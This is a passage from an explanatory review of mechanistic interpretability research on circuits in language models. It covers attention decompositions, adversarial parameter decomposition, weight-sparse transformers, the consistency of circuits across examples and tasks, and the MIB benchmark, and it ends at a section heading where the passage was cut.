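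In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested an 18-layer model for superposition. They trained features that move information between positions using a learned mixture of heads, and compared them with features that could each use only one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. They also found signs that some attention features extend across layers. They caution that these results are preliminary.

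He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the heads with smaller units. Their method, Lorsa, does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP layer, using thousands of units. Each unit has its own direction w for reading and its own direction o for writing:

activation = Σₛ (attention weight on position s) × (w · xₛ)

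output = activation × o

If a unit puts a weight of 0.8 on a word where w · x is 5 and the remaining 0.2 on words where w · x is 0, its activation is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Only the units with the largest activations contribute at each token.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
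| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

About a quarter of the learned units correspond to several original heads. One unit in Pythia performs induction for the word "you" after words such as "thank" or "with", and it is split almost evenly between heads 5.0 and 5.7. Its query features represent the current word, and its key features represent a "you" that followed the same word earlier.

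In Llama, three units copy the first number in "36+62=" to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

He and colleagues wanted each unit to have a simple attention pattern of its own, but performance dropped when they simplified the queries and keys. They therefore let groups of 64 units in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, share query and key weights. All units in a group attend to the same places, so QK attribution gives the same explanation for each, even when they seem to do unrelated things. Most units are never active. The method also treats each layer separately, so it can't capture features that extend across layers.

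### The Dallas graph with attention units

In February 2026, OpenMOSS, He's group at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders. On its software page, *Llamascopium*, the group calls the results complete replacement models because they replace both the attention layers and the MLP layers. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows the Dallas prompt traced this way in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

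The graph shows transcoder features as circles, as usual, and attention units as triangles. A step that moves information from one word to another, which used to be hidden inside an edge, can now be its own node. Selecting a triangle shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. Readers can use these to investigate why information moved from "Dallas" to a later word.

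Lin and colleagues present the graph as an example of the software. They don't report any interventions on it or how accurately the combined model reproduces Qwen's output, so the graph adds no evidence that Qwen answers in two steps. Accuracy is a concern because when Kamath and colleagues tried other ways of adding attention features to their graphs, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. He and colleagues also found that Lorsa's errors resemble those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, so the two methods may be missing the same information.

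We could instead change the model so that fewer heads are involved. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this by training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" then involved five attention heads, compared with more than forty in the original. On average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90% of the attribution, and calculating a graph took minutes instead of hours. But these graphs describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may reach its answers differently.

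## "The princess lost her crown": tracing through pieces of the weights

The nodes in the graphs so far have been attention heads, neurons, features or units that imitate part of a layer. Researchers describe them mostly by looking at activations, the numbers that change with every prompt. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that a network's weights and non-linear steps do the computing, and that activations are only what they compute on. They therefore try to explain a network by splitting its weights into pieces.

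They object to transcoders mainly because a transcoder has a different form from the layer it replaces. It is much wider and often uses different non-linear units, so it can learn a computation that the layer doesn't perform, as Olah's transcoder for absolute values did. A graph of its features also doesn't show which weights an engineer would have to change to alter a behaviour. By contrast, any selection of pieces of the weights is still a possible set of weights for the same network.

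### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Two earlier methods from overlapping groups introduced the idea. Attribution-based parameter decomposition split a network's weights into parts that add up to the whole, with only a few in use on any input. Storing parts as large as the whole network is expensive, so stochastic parameter decomposition used smaller ones. Researchers applied both methods mainly to toy models. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, has four steps:

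1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces, W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Each U and V is a vector, and Δ is whatever the pieces fail to capture. A piece takes the dot product of its input with V and outputs U multiplied by the result. (The technical name for such a piece is a rank-one subcomponent.)
2. Use a second network to predict from the model's activations how important each piece is at each token. This causal importance, g, is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0, removing the piece there shouldn't change the output. If it is 1, the piece has to stay.
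3. Multiply each piece by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can end up with any strength between nothing and full.
4. Run the model with the masked pieces, compare its output with the original's using KL divergence, and adjust the pieces and the second network to reduce the difference. The model's own weights stay fixed.

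Suppose a piece has V = (0.6, 0.8) and U = (2, −1). On the input (5, 0), the dot product with V is 3, so the piece outputs 3U = (6, −3). On the input (4, −3), the dot product is 0, so the piece outputs (0, 0) and removing it changes nothing. A piece can also be unimportant because its output doesn't push any later neuron above zero. A matrix may have more pieces than rows, which lets the method separate computations that share the same neurons.

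The central requirement is

f(x, W′) ≈ f(x, W) for every choice of r, with W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … ,

where f is the model's output on the input x. (Δ gets a mask too, with its importance always set to 0.) Nobody can test every choice of r, so training uses two kinds of sample. One is random. For the other, an optimiser searches for the values of r that make the two outputs differ most, which is the adversarial part. The complete loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

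- the difference in output under adversarial masks
- the difference in output under random masks
- the total causal importance, which keeps the number of pieces in use small
- a penalty on pieces that are important often
- the size of Δ.

The fourth term is slightly larger for one piece that matters half the time than for two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time. Without it, a single piece could handle two unrelated computations that never occur together. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best way to keep pieces simple.

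### Removing pieces in any combination

A weaker rule would only require the output to stay the same when all the unimportant pieces are removed at once. Suppose that, on some prompt, piece A adds 3 to the logit for "her" and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker rule could label both unimportant. But removing only A lowers the logit by 3, and removing half of B raises it by 1.5. If unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination, A and B are both important.

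The difference matters when we combine explanations. Suppose a second prompt needs B but not A. Under the weaker rule, the combined set of pieces contains B without A, so the logit on the first prompt is 3 too low. Under the stricter rule, the first prompt's set contains both A and B, so the combined set works for both prompts.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For each training prompt, someone could invent a separate piece that produces the right output, and call that piece unimportant for every other prompt. This would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly without anyone looking inside the model. The stricter rule excludes this scheme because the invented pieces would interfere with one another whenever some of them stayed switched on.

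The rule also covers OR pairs. Removing both pieces changes the output, so at least one must count as important, but the rule doesn't determine which.

Without limits on the adversary, however, the rule would be too strict. Suppose a model contains 100 circuits that a prompt doesn't use, and half of them add noise of +0.1 to a logit while the other half add −0.1, so the noise cancels. An adversary that removed only the negative half would raise the logit by 5, even though the model doesn't use these circuits on the prompt. The researchers therefore make it hard for the adversary to fit its masks to single texts. In training, it carries its values of r over from one batch to the next and gets only three steps to adjust them on each. In evaluation, it must use the same value for a given piece on every text in a batch, so it has to find flaws that affect many inputs.

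### The decomposed model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those for the vocabulary, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, and on average about 205 had an importance above 0 at each token. The second network, which predicts importance, is much larger than the model, with more than 500 million parameters based on its listed dimensions.

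These are the losses when the pieces replace the original weights, without Δ:

| What stays in the model | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Pieces under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
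| Each piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The roughly 205 pieces in use at each token therefore perform about as well as the original model did 12% of the way through its training. That is better than it sounds, because most of a model's learning happens early in training. The only comparable figure the team found was 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though comparing the two assumes that both models were trained with similar efficiency.

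The adversarial results are weaker. Under random masks, the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.24. An adversary that searches for longer finds worse and worse masks:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces change the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, for the reason illustrated by the noisy circuits, but they expect that decompositions can be made much more robust. They don't know how robust a decomposition must be before explanations of single prompts can be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

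### How the pieces compare with transcoders

The team replaced all four MLP layers at once with either transcoders or the important pieces, and measured how much the loss rose. The pieces did better whether the team counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer or active parameters. But the comparison wasn't equal, because the team had trained the pieces to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output.

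When the transcoders also trained on the final output, this clear advantage disappeared. Under the conditions they had trained for, some raised the loss by only about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the pieces. What remained was an advantage in stability. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders:

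| | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | about 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Pieces | about 0.32–0.42 | about 0.32–0.42 |

The numbers are increases in loss. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with earlier errors had learned to compensate for those errors as well as to imitate the MLP layers.

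The pieces were also less likely than transcoder features to split into narrower versions. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time (counted slightly differently from above), whereas transcoders used nearly all their available features. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for the pieces.

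But ordinary transcoders gave more consistent results than the pieces when the team repeated the training with different random starting values. The features of per-layer transcoders had close matches in the new run, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the U and V vectors of the pieces and 0.28 for whole pieces. Transcoders trained on the final output were no more consistent than the U and V vectors, so the training objective may be partly responsible. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters, because one network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Even so, a claim about what a particular piece does applies to one decomposition, and another run might divide the same work differently.

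### Pieces that cross attention heads

Kamath and colleagues explained attention scores in Haiku by pairing features at two words. The same arithmetic works with pieces of the query and key matrices. If x is the vector at the word that receives information and y the vector at a word it might attend to, the score in head h is the sum, over every query piece q and key piece k, of

(V_q · x) × (U_q,h · U_k,h) × (V_k · y),

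where U_q,h and U_k,h are the parts of the two output vectors that belong to head h. The middle factor also depends on the distance between the words, because the model rotates queries and keys according to position. Since a piece can write to several heads, a single pair can account for behaviour that is spread over all of them.

In the second layer, one such pair makes the heads attend to recent words. Both pieces are important on more than 96% of tokens, and their product is largest at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent words fell sharply. Removing other query pieces made little difference.

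Another pair combines a query piece for forms of "to be" with a key piece for "it", and so detects phrases such as "it is". The pair's effect is mostly in one head. The detector is crude, because a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Two pathways to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept all the pieces fixed and calculated new importance values for this prompt. They minimised the number of important pieces while keeping the probability of "her" after "lost" high. Then they connected the remaining pieces with attributions:

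edge from s to t = (direct effect of a_s on a_t, per unit) × a_s × g_s.

Here a is the dot product of a piece's input with its V, and g_s is the importance of the source. Blocking the gradient at all other pieces isolates the direct effect.

In the simpler version of this search, they removed everything unimportant completely. Only six pieces remained, in two pathways:

- Four pieces carry the gender of "princess". Two in the first MLP layer respond to the word. A value piece in the last attention layer picks up their output, and an output piece adds the result to the residual stream at "lost".
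- Two pieces in the third MLP layer respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

Both pathways make sense, and some independent evidence supports them. Removing the attention output piece from the whole model changed its most likely next word to "his". One of the verb pieces distinguishes uses of the same word, since it is important at the first "like" in "I'd like to do something like this" but not at the second. The six pieces alone also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

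For the second version of the search, the unimportant pieces also had to be removable under random and adversarial masks. This left 150 pieces. The table gives the probability of "her", and of "his" for the corresponding prompt about a prince, when all the other pieces are removed completely, masked at random or masked by the adversary:

| Prompt and graph | Whole model | Others removed | Others random | Others adversarial |
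|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, 6 pieces | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Princess, 150 pieces | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince, 160 pieces | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six pieces alone give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. As with the GPT-2 circuits that scored above 100%, this suggests that something that normally makes the answer less likely is missing. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the six pieces don't suppress pathways that would lead to other words. The adversary can leave enough of those pathways switched on to make "her" almost impossible.

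The six pieces also include no query or key pieces. With all of those removed, every attention score is zero, so each head should spread its attention evenly over "The", "princess" and "lost". In the 150-piece graph, a key piece at "princess" contributes strongly to the gender pathway, as part of the model's general tendency to attend to the previous word. The six-piece graph therefore produces the right word partly by a different mechanism from the model's.

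### Small circuits found by simple masking

A second prompt, "< u , v", shows the same problem without relying only on the adversary. The model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and an adversarially pruned graph has 158 pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the graph's output pieces for the second attention layer at "v" from the whole model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. When they removed the same pieces from the graph and also deleted everything outside it, the probability stayed at about 1. When they used adversarial masks instead, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the whole model.

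These pieces matter partly because they help the next attention layer find the opening bracket. They carry information about the bracket to "v", where it contributes to a query for an opening delimiter. Simple masking would have wrongly labelled this step unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem probably affects any method that finds a small circuit by masking the rest of the network without an adversary, which includes the methods used in much of the research on circuits. If so, a circuit that reproduces an output with the rest of the network removed is enough to produce that output, but other parts may also help produce it in the full network. Wang and colleagues' completeness test for GPT-2 was also meant to catch such omissions.

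The adversarial test may make a circuit look larger than it should. With only one prompt, the adversary can't be forced to use the same masks on many texts, so it could exploit noise specific to that prompt. To limit this, the researchers let it choose masks only for pieces that the original importance network had marked as relevant to the prompt. The 150-piece graph is also incomplete, since the adversary still lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. The graph is hard to read, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all of it. The six pieces in the small graph correspond almost exactly to the strongest connections in the larger graph's two main pathways, so the small graph is better understood as an outline of the larger one than as a mistake.

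The graph for "The prince lost" shares 95 pieces with the princess graph at the same positions, including the verb pathway, but lacks the pieces that carry femaleness. When the researchers reduced the prince graph to six pieces, the four that carry information from "prince" were less specific to one gender than their counterparts for "princess", although they were active more often in male contexts. With only these six pieces, the model completed the princess prompt with "his". This suggests that "his" is the default and that evidence of a female subject overrides it.

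Since the pieces are parts of the weights, an engineer can also change one directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that is active at the start of emoticons and replaced its U so that it promotes the letter "o", which turns the emoticons into surprised faces such as ":o". For comparison, they trained a small adjustment to the same matrix. With 947 training examples, the adjustment made the same change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but more on other text. They also picked a task that only a few pieces handle, so this is weak evidence that understanding the pieces makes editing easier.

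### Edges without functions

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph. A computational graph contains the function that produces each node from the nodes before it, which is enough to calculate the model's output. An attribution graph has only a number on each edge, and these numbers aren't enough to calculate the output without running the original model.

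Different functions can give the same edges. Suppose pieces A and B both have an activation of 2, and a later piece computes either A + B or A × B / 2. In both cases, raising either A or B by 1 raises the output by 1, so both edges are 1 × 2 = 2. If we remove both A and B, the output falls by 4 in the first case but by only 2 in the second. The first function has no interaction in the strict sense and the second is entirely an interaction, but their graphs are the same.

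As in attribution patching, gradients can also give the wrong size for an effect where the response is flat. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the piece responsible for the high score could shift the attention to other words.

The missing functions are easy to supply for the query, key and value matrices and for the first matrix of each MLP layer, because the inputs to these matrices are weighted sums of the outputs of earlier pieces, apart from normalisation. They are harder to supply for the attention output matrix, which comes after the softmax, and for the second matrix of each MLP layer, which comes after thousands of neurons that may each respond to a combination of many pieces.

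The researchers have some reason to hope that these combinations are manageable. If two unrelated computations interfered with each other inside a layer, the model would make mistakes, so training should keep them apart. The researchers also measured how often two pieces send large inputs to the same neurons at the same time. In the first MLP layer, most pairs overlapped very little. Many of the larger overlaps were between related pieces or involved a few pieces that overlapped with almost everything. The second layer had many more large overlaps. The researchers call the measure crude, and it doesn't show whether an overlap affects the output. They have only applied it to this small model, and they don't yet know whether the approach will work on larger ones.

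### Training a model to have few connections

We can avoid some of these difficulties by training a model to have simpler weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. According to a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage is that we can be certain there are few interactions, with no small interfering weights left over.

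The models learned to predict Python code. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do a task while every other node stayed at its average. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive after either kind of opening mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.
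2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, it attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, each a single weight. Its four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that the researchers could imagine understanding them without knowing the task in advance. A dense model with the same overall loss needs circuits about 16 times larger, averaged over the study's 20 tasks. Unlike the graph for "The princess lost", the 12-node circuit describes the whole task rather than one prompt.

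Another circuit, which closes nested lists, estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. The researchers predicted that longer lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Longer lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. A list of attributions wouldn't have been enough to predict this; the researchers needed to know the function that produces the signal.

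Making a model sparser without changing its size produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models are also so inefficient to train that the researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models. Each of the three circuits they explained by hand took about a day of work, even though they chose tasks that looked simple.

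Small circuits in sparse models may also be misleading. Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing a circuit ruins the model's performance on the task and that the circuit works when every other node is fixed at its average. But the second test fixes all those nodes at once, so it doesn't rule out the kind of omission that an adversary found in the princess graph. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduces the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives a more favourable result for individual weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models seem to have an explanation of their own, unlike in the dense model Pythia-70M.

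To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges. A bridge before every attention and MLP layer translates activations between the models in either direction. During training, they also start some runs in one model and finish them in the other, and they train the sparse model to make these mixed runs reproduce the dense model's output. They call their results with bridges preliminary. Bushnaq and colleagues objected to transcoders because a transcoder is a stand-in with a different form from the original. The same is true of the sparse model, although the mixed runs test the match at many points inside the network rather than only at the end.

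## Do the circuits hold across examples, tasks and methods?

The graph for Dallas explains one answer to one prompt. To explain how a model does a whole task, such as adding two numbers, researchers usually combine results from many prompts. Most automated methods do this in three steps:

1. For each example xᵢ, calculate a score s(e, xᵢ) for every edge e, for instance with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much patching the edge would change the output.
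2. Average each edge's scores over all n examples: s(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(e, xᵢ).
3. Keep the edges with the highest averages, adding more until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness, often 80%.

The second step assumes that the model handles every example the same way. Suppose edge A scores 0.5 on every example, while edge B scores 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.5, so the circuit includes both but doesn't show that B matters on only half the examples. An edge that scores 1 on half the examples and −1 on the rest averages zero, so the circuit leaves it out.

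### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. One of their tasks was addition. Another was entity binding, where a model reads something like "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what one of the boxes contains. They found three circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, each with 5% of the model's edges, and measured their faithfulness on both tasks. A score of 1 matches the whole model, and 0 matches the model with everything ablated:

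| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit fails on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit fails on addition, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% also appear in both of the other circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The procedure had put two mechanisms into one circuit, and this could not be detected from the circuit's high faithfulness. Rai and colleagues got similar results with other task pairs, models and scoring methods.

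These percentages also suggest that the circuits are larger than necessary. All three have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on addition.

Researchers don't normally mix tasks like this, but one task may also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content. They then tested whether the circuit for one variant was about as faithful on a second variant as the second variant's own circuit, allowing for random variation. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants in three models:

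| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

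When a circuit transfers from one task to another but not back, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may only overlap. In Llama, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work for sums of three. This is consistent with the three-number mechanism including the two-number one. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms.

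Comparing lists of edges would have been less informative. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Its median was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, but it was almost the same for pairs that transferred in one direction (0.55) as for pairs that transferred in both (0.54).

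### Grouping examples before averaging

Rai and colleagues suggest dividing the examples into groups first and finding a circuit for each group. For each example, they make a list marking which edges account for 99% of its total attribution. They compress each list to 20 numbers, group similar ones with a standard clustering algorithm, and apply an ordinary circuit-finding method to each group.

This separated different tasks well. On a mixture of two-name and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2, it produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups produced such a separation in two of the seven pairs.

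For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many variants to expect within a task, because it otherwise made too many groups. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ. A circuit that works on one group and fails on another supports such a hypothesis. However, the groups and the circuits are both based on the same attribution scores, so an error in the scores could affect both. Researchers also still have to work out what each group's circuit does.

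### Parts that every task needs

A circuit that works on all examples of a task may still reveal nothing particular to that task, because the model might need the same parts for everything it does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples, and whether they are specific, meaning that removing them harms their own task more than other tasks.

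They used five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the two-name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. A task's circuit S consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits Cᵢ. They defined three measures:

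- Reuse is the average share of a per-example circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.
- Necessity is (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without S) / (accuracy of the intact model). The random set is matched to S in size and in types of node but contains none of its nodes.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy when they remove the task's own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task when they remove the circuits of the other five.

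For example, if accuracy on addition falls by 60 points without the addition circuit and by an average of 55 points without one of the others, the gap is only 5 points. Li and Subramani did all this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the nodes (components) and once with individual MLP neurons. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
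|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of components recur from example to example but are hardly specific to their task. Circuits of neurons are task-specific but vary more between examples. Both kinds of circuit usually matter for the task, but necessity was low for Boolean logic at both levels, and removing the neuron circuit for the two-name task didn't change accuracy on that task.

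The components lack specificity partly because there are few to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a per-example circuit contains about 23. In the Gemma models, more than 90% of the components that EAP-IG selects for a task are MLP layers, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of those, so the circuits for any two tasks are bound to share most of their components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task.

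The components that differ between tasks' circuits aren't usually task-specific either. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked, they usually harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own. Addition was the exception. When they removed the components particular to its circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

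The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. The scores could be noisy, or the model could be doing different things on different examples. But the model could also be applying one general strategy with different neurons each time. For example, most sums wouldn't need Haiku's feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9.

Li and Subramani tested whether sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to represent recognisable concepts, offer a good compromise. In their preliminary results on Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about as specific, with a gap of 28.3% of the model's original accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons.

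The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A list of the components "for addition" may therefore reflect the scoring method more than addition itself. The comparison doesn't show which method is better, so we need a common test.

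### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same models, prompts and patches. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks include the two-name task, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours and science. Researchers upload their results, which the benchmark scores on hidden test prompts.

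In the circuit track, a method ranks the parts of the model. The benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from this ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and patches everything outside each circuit with values from another prompt. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the average faithfulness of a method's circuits over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is their average distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits match the model at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If the smaller half of those circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 instead, CPR would rise to 1.25, but CMD would worsen to 0.25. A method can push faithfulness above 1 by leaving out parts that lower the right answer's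 score, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2. CPR is therefore suited to finding what helps the model succeed, and CMD to finding everything that affects the answer.

EAP-IG did best overall among the methods Mueller and colleagues tested. On the two-name task in GPT-2, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. Harder tasks left more room for improvement, and the best CMD on the harder science questions in Llama was 0.18.

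The estimates sometimes did better than patching every edge exactly. On the two-name task in Qwen, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, while EAP-IG had 0.02. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and scored how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest (0.5 is chance). A version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, and exact patching scored 0.28. They suggest that exact patching did badly partly because it is slow, which limited them to fewer examples. It also patches one edge at a time, so it can't measure the effect of changing many edges together, as we saw with AND and OR pairs.

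Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods and raised CPR for the two-name task in GPT-2 from 1.85, the EAP-IG result, to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose average score changed sign when they resampled the examples, and adjusted the mix of positive and negative edges. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but the score on Llama's colour questions was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from a simpler method.

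### The current leader

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, reported the highest score so far. Their method learns one number s for every part of the model. At each training step, it picks a random budget k and gives each part the strength

m = σ(s + c), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where it chooses c so that all the strengths add up to k. A part with strength m keeps that share of its own value and takes the rest from a run on another prompt. The method then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to preserve the original answer.

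Suppose training assigns three parts the numbers 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their strengths are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The parts always rank in the same order and every strength increases with the budget, so smaller circuits fit inside larger ones. Earlier methods for learning such masks required training a separate one for each circuit size.

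The team reports that the method ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its rankings also transferred between related tasks. Two attention heads in Llama ranked high for addition, for subtraction and for arithmetic with months.

However, a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does. CMD measures the average distance from 1, which can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1, so the average CMD of these circuits must be at least 4.6. Even random rankings do better, with a CMD of about 0.7. The method was trained to increase the same logit difference that CPR measures, so its high CPR is not evidence that its circuits describe how the model normally behaves.

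Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high scores at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. Circuits with more than half of the edges also account for half of the total, although researchers mostly want small circuits. They therefore propose compactness, which measures how often the right answer still scores higher than the alternative and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, their method was better than integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of node.

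### Looking for the carried one

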